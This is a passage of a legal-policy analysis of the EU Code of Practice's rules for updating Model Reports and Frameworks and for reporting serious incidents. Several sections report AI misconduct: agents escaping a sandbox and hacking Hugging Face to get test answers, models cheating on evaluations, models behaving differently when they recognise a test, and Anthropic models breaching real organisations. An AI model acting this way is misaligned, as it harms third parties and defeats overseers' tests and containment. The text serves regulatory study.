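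Appendix 2 can help a company decide whether to update a Model Report, but it is more useful for ruling out a material change than for proving one. If a new version meets all three conditions for every risk when compared with the version in the last report, it has probably not changed materially. But a version that fails them may not have changed materially either, because it can score 5 points higher than the reference and still be far below any risk tier. A company can explain in its Framework how it will make these comparisons. The example Framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a section on them.

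### Six hard cases

Post-training that raises a model's cyber scores suggests that the safety documentation needs an update, because it is one of the listed kinds of change and bears directly on one of the four specified risks. This is true even if the company only wanted a better programming assistant and the gain in hacking ability was a side effect. The company can avoid an update if the gain is small compared with the distance to the next risk tier and the Justification doesn't depend on the old score. For example, if the company had argued that any score below 45% was acceptable, a rise from 20% to 23% may be immaterial, but a rise from 43% to 46% would be material. Because the change is deliberate, the company would have to finish any necessary update before releasing the changed model.

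Adding a browser tool changes a model's affordances even if its weights stay the same. The model can now look up current information, fill in forms and come across web pages written to mislead it. Whether this change is material depends largely on the earlier tests. Under Appendix 3.2, the company must test a model with the tools it plans to add or is considering adding. It must also take account of tools used with similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. If the original evaluations included a comparable browser, the Justification may already cover the change. If they didn't, an update is more likely to be needed.

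*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes models have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. It argues that this assumption may not hold for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human oversight. Point 2 of Measure 7.6 partly addresses this criticism, because under it a new tool can justify an update even without further training of the model.

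**The same weights with ten times the inference compute.** The earlier tests matter here too. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks with its normal compute budget and 38% with ten times as much, and the Justification holds up to 40%. A company that tested both settings can offer the larger budget without changing its argument, but one that tested only the normal budget has to test the larger one before it can call the change immaterial. It probably should have done so at the start, since Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match what malicious users could get out of the model, and some of those users can pay for more compute.

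The company might also use the extra compute to run ten times as many copies of the model. The quality of each answer would stay the same, but someone who wants to influence an election could hold ten times as many conversations. The company would then have to look at the manipulation risk even if no benchmark score changed.

A **new system prompt** usually doesn't require an update. Rewriting the prompt makes the copy in the Model Report outdated, but Commitment 7 requires a company to keep the report up to date "as specified in Measure 7.6", and under that measure an outdated detail matters only if it weakens the Justification. Making the model's tone friendlier doesn't weaken it. An update is likely to be needed if the old prompt told the model to refuse certain requests and the company had relied on those refusals, or if the new prompt tells the model to carry out tasks without asking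 for confirmation.

**A version with fewer safeguards for vetted users** points towards an update unless the Model Report already covers it. The glossary's definition of a model expressly includes versions with few or no safeguards. A company could argue that the model's abilities are the same and that only trusted people can use them. This argument has some force, because Measure 5.1 lists restricting access to vetted users as a safeguard in its own right. The company has to make it in the report, though, because the old Justification relied on a filter, while the new one relies on the company's ability to check who its users are, notice misuse, and prevent theft of their accounts. Matching scores alone would not let the company call the version similarly safe, because the third condition is about the difference in safeguards.

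A smaller model distilled from a larger one, meaning trained to imitate it, tends to be less capable, which usually weighs against needing an update. It may well qualify as similarly safe or safer. The company still has to check whether the smaller model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original, and whether the method of distribution has changed. A small model may run on an ordinary computer. If the company publishes its weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the company can no longer monitor or withdraw the model effectively.

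A distilled model may also be either a version of the original or a model of its own. The European Commission reads the word "model" broadly partly because of techniques such as distillation, which supports treating the distilled model as a version. But if the smaller model had its own large pre-training run, that run seems to begin a new lifecycle. In its annex on training compute, the Commission allows for both possibilities by excluding the original's compute from the distilled model's total "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If the distilled model is separate and carries systemic risk, it needs its own assessment and Model Report before release, though a joint report with the original may be possible.

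### Ten small updates

A company can also change a model substantially through a series of small updates. Suppose it assesses a version that scores 60 on a cyber benchmark and sends the AI Office the Model Report. The company treats differences of up to one point as negligible. It then releases ten updates that each raise the score by 0.8 points, bringing it to 68.

| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the assessed version |
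|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 61.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 67.2 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 68.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |

If the company compares each version only with the one before, it never finds more than a negligible difference, and the model could improve indefinitely without a new assessment. The second update already exceeds the margin when compared with the version the company assessed. The steady rise also shows that the gains are real, because random measurement error alone would put the eleven scores in strictly rising order only about once in 40 million times.

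The wording of Measure 7.6 supports comparing an update with the assessed version. The company must ask whether the Justification in its latest Model Report, which relied on a score of 60, has been materially undermined. Releasing update 7 doesn't change that Justification, so update 7 can't become the starting point for judging update 8. The exception to the six-monthly update for unchanged models also uses the last Model Report or update that the company gave the AI Office as its starting point.

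A small change to a model can require an update if it is the one that makes an argument in the safety documentation fail. Measure 7.6 refers to "a deliberate change", in the singular, which a company could read as meaning that each change must be material by itself. But that phrase comes from the rule on when the company must complete an update, not from the test for whether one is due.

Appendix 2 leads to the same result, though less directly. A reference released after the Code's publication must have gone through a Full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. If the company releases update 1 without either, update 1 can't serve as the reference for update 2, and the company has to compare update 2 with the version that scored 60. The appendix also measures "minor increases" against the reference, so they add up across updates.

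The text is less clear on whether update 1 can become a reference itself if the company did assess it but shortened the assessment because the version counted as similarly safe. The rule on lost references suggests that it can't. That rule requires a company to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the Full risk assessment, so a shortened assessment seems to be incomplete. Recital (i) supports this stricter reading, because a chain of shortened assessments would let the risk grow without anyone examining the total. The chain would also let the company avoid the six-monthly update, which isn't due for a model that is similarly safe for every identified risk. The company could argue in response that it completed everything the Code required for a similarly safe version.

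Any model on the market before the Code's publication can be a reference without a Full risk assessment. For comparisons, the glossary defines "model" as a single version, so a version from 2026 doesn't qualify through its predecessor from early 2025, even though the Commission treats later versions as the same model.

A company that compares each update with the assessed version doesn't necessarily need a new Model Report at the second update. Suppose the relevant risk tier begins at 75 and the company has set a safety margin of 8 points, so its Justification holds up to a score of 67. From the second update, the company can rely on Appendix 2 only if it shows that the gain is minor and causes no material increase in risk, and showing this becomes harder with every release. The Justification fails at the ninth update, when the score reaches 67.2, or earlier if another premise fails. The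 company must then carry out a full risk assessment before it releases that version. If the assessment shows that the risks are acceptable and the AI Office receives the updated report, later versions can be compared with the version at 67.2.

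## Incidents and new information as grounds for an update

Points 4 and 5 of Measure 7.6 cover grounds for an update that can arise without any change to the model: serious incidents, near misses, and findings that cast doubt on the tests behind the Model Report. A company often isn't the first to hear of these, so the Code also requires it to look for them.

### Post-market monitoring

Under Measure 3.5, a company monitors each model from its release until its retirement. According to Samwald and colleagues, the main purposes are to show whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and to "inform whether a Model Report update is necessary". A company that finds nothing because it hardly looked may therefore have breached Measure 3.5, even if it knew of no grounds for an update.

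The measure lists eleven methods as examples. Several collect information from outsiders through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms or bug bounties (rewards for people who report a flaw). The company can also search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model. It can analyse logs in ways that protect users' privacy, follow up breaches of its usage rules, support academic research on the model, and talk regularly with the people the model affects. The list also includes monitoring things only the company can see, such as reasoning traces that it hides from users.

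A company must take the list into account but needn't use every method, and the sensible choice depends on its Justification. If the company argued that its filter is hard to get around, a bug bounty will test that claim better than a survey of users. If it argued that few people use the model for biology, the logs are more useful. A company that has published its model's weights can't see what people do with the model on their own computers, so it has to rely more on public sources. A company that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

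Independent evaluators are another source of new information. The company must give an "adequate number" of them (the Code doesn't specify how many) free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces if there are any, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Testers who have only the protected version can't easily tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is hiding it. The company selects the evaluators using criteria it has published. It must not train its models on their test runs without permission. It also must not take legal or technical action against them for their findings, provided they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data.

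For serious incidents, Measure 9.1 adds police and media reports, research papers and incident databases to the sources a company must review. The company must also tell customers and users about any channels for reporting an incident directly.

### Serious incidents and near misses

The AI Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

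- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss causes none of these harms. Suppose a model that helps run an electricity grid issues an instruction that would cause a long blackout, and an engineer happens to notice and cancels it. The model's error is the same as if the blackout had happened, so the near miss is equally strong evidence about whether the model is safe. It may be stronger evidence about the Justification than a real blackout with a different cause.

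Point 4 also covers incidents and near misses that involve a "similar model", which the glossary defines as a general-purpose model that the company assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. It may be a competitor's model, and it need not carry systemic risk itself. If criminals get around a competitor's filter and use its model in a serious attack, a company with a comparable model and the same type of filter has to check whether its own safety argument depends on that filter. The argument probably still holds if the attack succeeded only because one of the competitor's customers left a password on a public website.

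A company may learn of a competitor's incident from the press or through private channels. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes voluntary information sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, though it adds that details of how they use it are unclear. A company warned privately about a similar model can hardly claim later that it had no grounds to examine its own.

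These channels matter because, as GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes, the EU doesn't require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. A developer may report an incident to the AI Office while competitors with similar models never hear of it.

### Tests that prove wrong or out of date

Point 5 first lists developments that undermine the "external validity" of an evaluation, which is how well its results predict a model's behaviour outside the test. Suppose a company's model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test, and researchers later show that the model can recognise the test and refuses less often when it takes the requests to be real. The 99% figure still accurately describes the test, but the company can no longer use it to support a claim about how the model responds to real users.

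Errors in a test are also grounds for an update, because point 5 ends with a general clause covering anything else that suggests the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. In a hypothetical case, a model solved 28 of 80 hacking tasks, or 35%, and the company's Justification held only for scores up to 40%. Someone later discovers that 12 of the tasks were impossible to pass because the grading software rejected every correct answer. Without those tasks, the model's score is 28 of 68, or 41%, so the Justification no longer holds, even though nobody has run a new test.

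Overstating the model's hacking ability would do less damage than understating it. If test answers had leaked into the model's training data, its score would be too high, but an argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous would still hold. In tests of safeguards, an inflated score is the more damaging error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

According to a METR report cited in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), models "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest evaluation tasks. A score obtained by cheating overstates how well the model does the task, but the cheating may reveal an ability or inclination that the test wasn't designed to measure. A company that just deletes the inflated score would lose that evidence.

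Better evaluation methods are grounds for an update only if they "materially improve" the state of the art, so a slightly harder benchmark isn't enough. Even a large improvement doesn't by itself show that the old result was wrong. Suppose researchers publish a new prompting method that raises the scores of three similar models by 6 to 9 points. A company that hasn't yet tried the method probably has reasonable grounds for an update if its model is 4 points below its stated limit, but probably not if the model is 25 points below.

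### The incident report and the Model Report update

A serious incident can also oblige a company to send the AI Office an incident report, which is a separate document from the Model Report. This duty comes from Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which sets no deadline more precise than "without undue delay". As of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted such mandates for general-purpose AI. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadlines for the initial report, which apply save in exceptional circumstances:

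| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

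The five days seem to be calendar days, since the Code uses the term "business days" elsewhere. The period begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that learns in September that its model was involved in a June attack still has the full five days. It is enough for the company to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model contributed to the harm, even indirectly.

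The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role in them, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident is resolved only when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so reporting may continue for months after a short incident.

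On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for serious-incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

The Model Report follows its own timetable, which requires only an update within a reasonable time. It also depends on a different question. For the incident report, the company asks what harm occurred and whether its model contributed. For the update, it asks whether its argument about systemic risk still holds. One duty can therefore arise without the other:

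| Event | Incident report? | Model Report update? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software built on the model suggests a wrong dose and a patient dies. The Model Report had allowed for isolated errors of this kind. | Yes, within 10 days | Probably not |
| The model issues a dangerous instruction to an electricity grid, and an engineer cancels it in time. | No, because no harm occurred | Yes, if the Justification relied on the model not doing this |
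| A competitor's similar model takes part in a serious cyberattack. | Not by this company | Yes, if the attack disproves something this company's Justification also assumes |
| Testers find that a hacking test understated the model's ability. | No | Yes, if the corrected score undermines the Justification |
| The company's own agents break into another company's systems. | Yes, within 5 days, if the breach is serious | Very likely |

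The hospital case is open to dispute, because on a literal reading of point 4 the death alone would call for an update. The general test weighs against an update, provided the company has checked that the error was isolated. If the same error turned up in forty hospitals, the company could no longer treat it as a local fault.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes evaluations, documentation and incident reports as a single pipeline, in which incident reports show where the evaluations and documentation fell short. The Code makes this link through the root cause analysis, which must cover any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. If a company reports that a filter failed in an incident, but its Model Report still relies on that filter, the AI Office has two contradictory documents from the same company.

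### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model that OpenAI had not released. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to obtain the answers to the test. Nobody seems to have told them to do so. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

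Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attack came from its own agents. GovAI notes that OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. If the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach under Measure 9.3, the initial report was due within five days. A likely connection is enough to start that period. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates its finding that its agents had likely carried out the attack to 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July. The reporting duty already applied then, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August.

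The case for a duty to report was weaker in the United States. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider it unclear whether the attack met these conditions, and GovAI reports that Californian officials said it fell below the state's threshold. Measure 9.3 of the Code does not require deception or a catastrophic risk.

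The attack gave OpenAI several reasons to revisit its Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- The agents had shown what they could do against a real company's defences, which a benchmark can only approximate.
- They had gone far beyond their task without instructions. Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists a model's disregard for legal duties, and collusion with other AI systems, among the propensities that can give rise to systemic risk.
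- OpenAI could no longer take the scores from the affected test at face value.

Tech Policy Press reported that experts saw two long-recognised risks in the case: loss of control over advanced systems and the use of models for cyberattacks. Both are among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

The Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, and a Model Report must describe the versions that the company itself uses. If OpenAI had argued that it could safely contain such versions during tests, the attack disproved that argument. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI made that argument, because the full Model Report goes only to the AI Office. A Justification that relied on the product's filters might be unaffected, since OpenAI could reply that it had removed the filters on purpose and that customers never had access to the version without them. The attack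 also raised doubts about OpenAI's company-wide testing procedures, and OpenAI later announced a revision of its safety rules.

Other developers had reason to review their own Model Reports, because the attack may have involved a model similar to theirs. They had to check whether they, too, had assumed that a sandbox would contain the model or that their agents would keep to their assigned tasks.

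Anthropic soon had its own incidents to examine. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. If these were serious incidents, Anthropic had to report them too. Measure 9.3 allows a company to combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident.

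The two cases affect different parts of a Justification. OpenAI's agents overcame a barrier, which is evidence about their capabilities. Anthropic's models met no such barrier, so their case is better evidence of the company's test procedures and how the models behave when nothing stops them. Another developer with excellent sandboxes could still need to check that its staff had set them up correctly.

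### Whether similar incidents would be reportable

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report even for this attack.

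The Act leaves room for such doubts because Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A break-in is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four listed harms. The attack on Hugging Face could count as serious harm to property, if property includes computer systems and data. It could also have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, if the agents reached personal data. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. An agent that copied the answers to a test and left everything else intact might cause none of the four harms.

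Measure 9.3 mentions "a serious cybersecurity breach". This could mean that signatories have committed to reporting every serious breach, or the measure could only set deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. On the second reading, the entry on breaches would shorten the deadline from 15 days to 5 when, for example, a breach causes serious harm to property.

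The glossary supports the narrow reading because it states that the Act's definition of a term prevails over any competing interpretation. The broad reading better fits the measure's wording, which attaches the reporting duty to the breach and requires no further harm. It also fits the measure's examples, such as the theft of a model's weights, which may harm nobody at first but which the AI Office would need to know about early. Recital (i) also supports the broad reading.

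A signatory would be wise to report every serious breach, but the AI Office would probably find it difficult to fine one that didn't, because it can impose fines only for infringing the Act. The warning in Lawfare is therefore well founded under the Act but matters less for companies that follow the Code. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, can rely only on the Act's definition.

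The Commission's guidance hasn't yet settled the matter. In September 2025, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on serious incidents, but these concern Article 73, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). The draft mentions the separate duty in Article 55 but doesn't deal with it (European Commission, 2025).

On either reading, providers do not have to report near misses. If OpenAI had stopped its agents after they left the sandbox but before they reached Hugging Face, Measure 9.3 would not have required a report, although the escape would still have been a ground for updating the Model Report. For incident reports, the Code mentions near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident. GovAI recommends requiring providers to report near misses as well.

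An incident can also go unreported because the company doesn't know that its model was involved. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A smaller victim might not have noticed the attack or been able to trace it. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. It calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.

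Attributing an incident to a model is even harder when agents from several companies interact. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidelines on high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident. Measure 9.3 avoids part of this problem by including indirect involvement, but each company still has to find out what part its own model played.

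### Models used only inside the company

OpenAI's technical report states that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026) quotes this sentence in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, a Lawfare article, and argues that the AI Act may apply to models that a company uses but doesn't release, so companies can't assume these models are out of scope. This question matters more as companies use their own models to develop new ones.

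Several passages support her. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks from a model's development and use. Under Recital 115 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The Commission's guidelines also place the start of a model's lifecycle long before its release.

The Code is clearer than the Act. Signatories commit to continue developing or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable (Measure 4.2), and to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" (Commitment 9). Their Framework must take into account the models they are developing or using as well as those they sell.

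The strongest contrary reading is that the Act never applies to a model that a company never releases. Article 2(1) covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activities before release. On this reading, a recital can't extend the scope that the articles set. The word "development" in Article 55 still has a purpose, because a company that releases a model must account for risks that arose while it was building it.

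This reading is persuasive for a model that a company is only testing, but weaker for one it uses in its daily work. If a model writes much of a company's software, for example, it would be hard to call all of that work research or testing. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service offered to others and don't affect people's rights, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

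The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion probably doesn't apply in the Hugging Face case, since the Act uses the term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a test inside a sandbox. OpenAI's duty to report doesn't depend on the status of the research model, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack. The research model's status would matter if only an unreleased model had been involved.

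A company has to write a Model Report only before it places a model on the market, so a purely internal model has no report of its own to update. If the internal model comes from the same pre-training run as a released model, it counts as a version of that model under the Commission's guidelines, and the existing Model Report should cover it. If it comes from a new run, an incident involving the internal model affects the reports on released models only if those models are similar to it or the incident casts doubt on their Justifications in some other way.

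An internal model far more capable than anything the company sells may not count as similar. Arnold and Llerena expect that the most capable internal models will usually be ahead of public ones, and that the gap may grow. Incidents involving the models the AI Office knows least about may therefore be the least likely to lead to an update. GovAI proposes that mandatory incident reporting cover training, evaluation and internal use.

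If the company later decides to sell such a model, it must write a Model Report before the release. The report must describe how the company has used the model so far, and the risk assessment behind it must consider earlier incidents and near misses.

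## When the Safety and Security Framework must be reassessed

The Framework covers all of a signatory's models, so the rules for testing and protecting them belong there. A sandbox that fails to contain one model may also fail with the others. Measure 1.3 sets out when the signatory must review those rules and when it must rewrite them.

### Reviews and new versions

In a Framework assessment, the company checks whether its rules are still good enough and whether it has followed them. A Framework update is a new version of the text. The company must update the Framework "as appropriate", including "without undue delay" after an assessment, so that its contents stay current and it remains "at least state-of-the-art".

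An assessment that finds nothing to change does not have to end in a new version of the Framework, although the wording, read literally, could mean that every assessment does. In the Code, an "appropriate" step has to be necessary, and a new version that changes nothing isn't. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes this narrower reading, and has the company update its Framework after an assessment "indicates the need for an update". A company that finds nothing to change should still record why, because it may have to show the AI Office its key decisions.

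A company may also have to update the Framework without an assessment. For example, if it moves responsibility for cyber risk from one department to another, it has to correct the text but needn't review everything else. Every update needs the same kind of changelog as an updated Model Report.

Because a Framework must be state of the art, it can become outdated even if the company and its models stay the same. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at a given time. "State of the art" goes further and means the forefront of research, governance and technology. For instance, a company that tests its models with lists of questions falls behind once researchers show that long practical tasks reveal far more. The corresponding commitment in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* didn't include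 this standard and only required a Framework with the measures the company intended to take to keep systemic risks within acceptable levels.

### The two triggers

A company must assess its Framework every 12 months, counted from when it places the model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The annual assessment doesn't depend on such grounds, so it can uncover problems that nobody had noticed.

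Measure 1.3 gives three examples of grounds for an earlier assessment:

1. The company will materially change how it develops models, and it is reasonably foreseeable that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
2. A serious incident or near miss has involved one of the company's models or a similar model, and probably indicates that the risks of at least one of the company's own models are unacceptable.
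3. The risks of at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has developed new capabilities or propensities.

The first example concerns future changes, the second past events, and the third both. A company that decides in March to change how it trains its models starting in September may therefore have to assess its Framework in March. If it waited until September, it would start the training under rules it already had reason to consider inadequate.

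The second example is narrower than its counterpart in Measure 7.6, which applies regardless of what the incident indicates about the risks. An isolated fatal error in a hospital, for instance, probably wouldn't meet the narrower condition.

The third example is much broader, because a material change in risk is enough even if the risk remains acceptable. On a literal reading, a company whose models improve substantially three times a year would need three assessments. But a Framework is supposed to allow for improvement, which is why it includes a tier that the model hasn't reached. Progress within the existing tiers therefore does little to undermine the Framework, whereas an ability that doesn't fit any tier does undermine it. Suppose a company based its cyber tiers on how well a single agent attacks a single computer, and its agents then learn to coordinate attacks in groups of several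 hundred. The company should review the tiers because they no longer measure the danger adequately.

The general test covers adherence, although none of the three examples is specifically about it. A company that has largely stopped following its Framework must carry out an assessment even if all its models are safe.

### Adequacy and adherence

In the adequacy part of the assessment, the company examines whether the Framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks of its models. It must consider how the models are likely to develop and how people are likely to use them over the next 12 months.

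Suppose a company's highest cyber tier begins at 60% on a set of hacking tasks. Its best model scores 45%, and the company expects a new model to score 70% in eight months. The Framework may be adequate today, but it won't be for the whole year, because no tier would lie above the new model. The company should therefore define a higher tier and its safeguards before it has the new model.

The company can also compare its earlier forecasts with what happened. If it expected to reach a tier in 2028 but reached it in 2026, it may also reach other tiers sooner than forecast, and its safety margins may be too narrow. Forecasting was on the agenda at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories chaired by the AI Office, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

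For the adherence part of the assessment, the company must identify any instances since the last assessment in which it didn't follow the Framework, and the reasons for them. It must also identify any measures it needs to take to keep following the Framework. If either step reveals a risk that the company won't follow the Framework in the future, it must make a remediation plan as part of the assessment.

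The word "any" means that even minor lapses count, so a lapse too small to require an early assessment may still belong in the next annual one. The reasons matter because they determine the remedy. If staff skipped a test because a server had failed, the company may only need a spare server. If they skipped it because the sales department didn't want to postpone a launch, the company probably needs to change who can approve launches.

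A perfect record of adherence doesn't show that a Framework is adequate, since a company can easily follow rules that demand very little.

Measure 1.3 doesn't specify who should carry out the assessment or require an outside reviewer. However, Measure 8.1 requires companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that the company manages systemic risk adequately. In smaller companies, the board can contribute by approving the Framework assessment. The Code presumes that a company meets Measure 8.1 if, among other things, it has a senior manager who supports and monitors risk management and isn't also in charge of research or products. That separation helps in an adherence review because a head of product who wanted an early launch is poorly placed to judge whether the company had good reasons to skip a test.

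### Three events and the two documents

The triggers for a Framework assessment and a Model Report update both depend on reasonable grounds and material damage, but they protect different things. Three hypothetical events at the same company show the difference.

| Event | Model Report | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a jailbreak that defeats one model's filter | Update if the Justification relied on the filter | Assessment if the jailbreak exposes a fault in the company's general rules |
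| The company decides to train all future models with a new method | Usually no update for existing models | Assessment if the method could foreseeably make a model's risks unacceptable |
| Staff miss an internal evaluation | Update only if the gap or the late result undermines the Justification | Entry in the next annual assessment, or an early assessment if the lapse is material |

A **jailbreak**, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, affects the Model Report first. The third example in Measure 1.3 also covers safeguards that have become materially less effective, so on a literal reading the company must assess its Framework too. Whether the Framework is still adequate depends on its rules. If they required the company to search for jailbreaks and fix them quickly, and it did so, the rules worked. If they treated the kind of safeguard that failed as sufficient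 protection for every model in a certain tier, the company must reconsider that rule, even if nobody has yet attacked its other models.

The new training method mainly affects the Framework. Suppose the Framework relies on staff to check models' reasoning for signs of deception, and the method produces models whose reasoning people can't read. That safeguard won't work for any of the new models, so the company has to assess the Framework before it adopts the method. Each new model will also need its own Model Report before release. The existing models still reason in plain language, so their Justifications hold unless the company also uses the method to train them further.

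In the case of the **missed evaluation**, suppose the Framework requires a monthly cyber test and staff forget the one in April. If they run it in May and the score hasn't changed, the company can probably wait until the next annual assessment to examine the lapse. If staff miss every test from April to July, the company's adherence has probably been materially undermined and an assessment is due at once. The Model Report is affected if its Justification relied on monthly tests to detect new abilities early, because the company can no longer claim it would have noticed them. It is also affected if a test in August shows a score above the limit stated in the report.

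### Whether an update may weaken the Framework

Suppose a company's Framework requires expensive safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a hacking test. Its next model scores 63%. The company updates the Framework to raise the threshold to 70%, then releases the model without the safeguards. Measure 1.3 doesn't expressly forbid this or require a waiting period between changing a threshold and relying on it.

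There are good reasons to let companies relax some of their rules. They choose their own tiers, often with little evidence, and later research may show that a threshold was too low. If a model that scores 60% turns out to give attackers no real help, safeguards at that level cost money without making anyone safer. Recital (c) requires measures to be proportionate to the risk. Under Recital (f), if a company finds a more efficient method that is at least as safe, it should count as progress in the state of the art. A ban on relaxing rules would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible in their first Framework.

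The drafting history also suggests that companies have some freedom. According to *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final Code contains less detail on what Frameworks should include and relies more on general principles. METR reports that the final text dropped, among other elements, the third draft's requirement to define acceptance criteria in advance. That omission is limited evidence of freedom, because the final text still requires the Framework to describe and justify the criteria.

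The strongest objection to the update in the example comes from Measure 4.1, which requires the company to justify how its tiers ensure that each identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. A new threshold needs this justification as much as the original did, and the company can't provide it by pointing out that the next model would fail the old threshold.

The state-of-the-art standard also limits what a company can remove from its Framework. If other leading developers require certain safeguards for models with similar abilities, a Framework without them is hard to call state of the art, unless the company has something equally good. This limit is weaker if the whole industry relaxes its rules, because "best practice" depends on what providers accept. The state of the art also includes research and governance, so it doesn't have to decline when industry practice does, but the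 Code doesn't list the methods that belong to it.

Recital (a) refers to regular updates "in response to improving and emerging model capabilities", which suggests that Frameworks should generally become more demanding as models improve. Competition creates pressure to relax them, because a company may argue that its safeguards achieve little once a competitor offers an equally dangerous model without them. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office accepts clauses based on this argument only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

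The changelog makes it harder to weaken a Framework unnoticed. In the example, the company would have to record that it had raised the threshold from 60% to 70%, and why. A study published before the company tested its new model would be a credible reason. If the only new fact is the score of 63%, the AI Office can infer that the company probably fitted the rule to the model. But the Code doesn't require the company to label a change as a weakening or to compare the level of protection before and after, so a vague entry about "recalibrated thresholds" could conceal a weakening.

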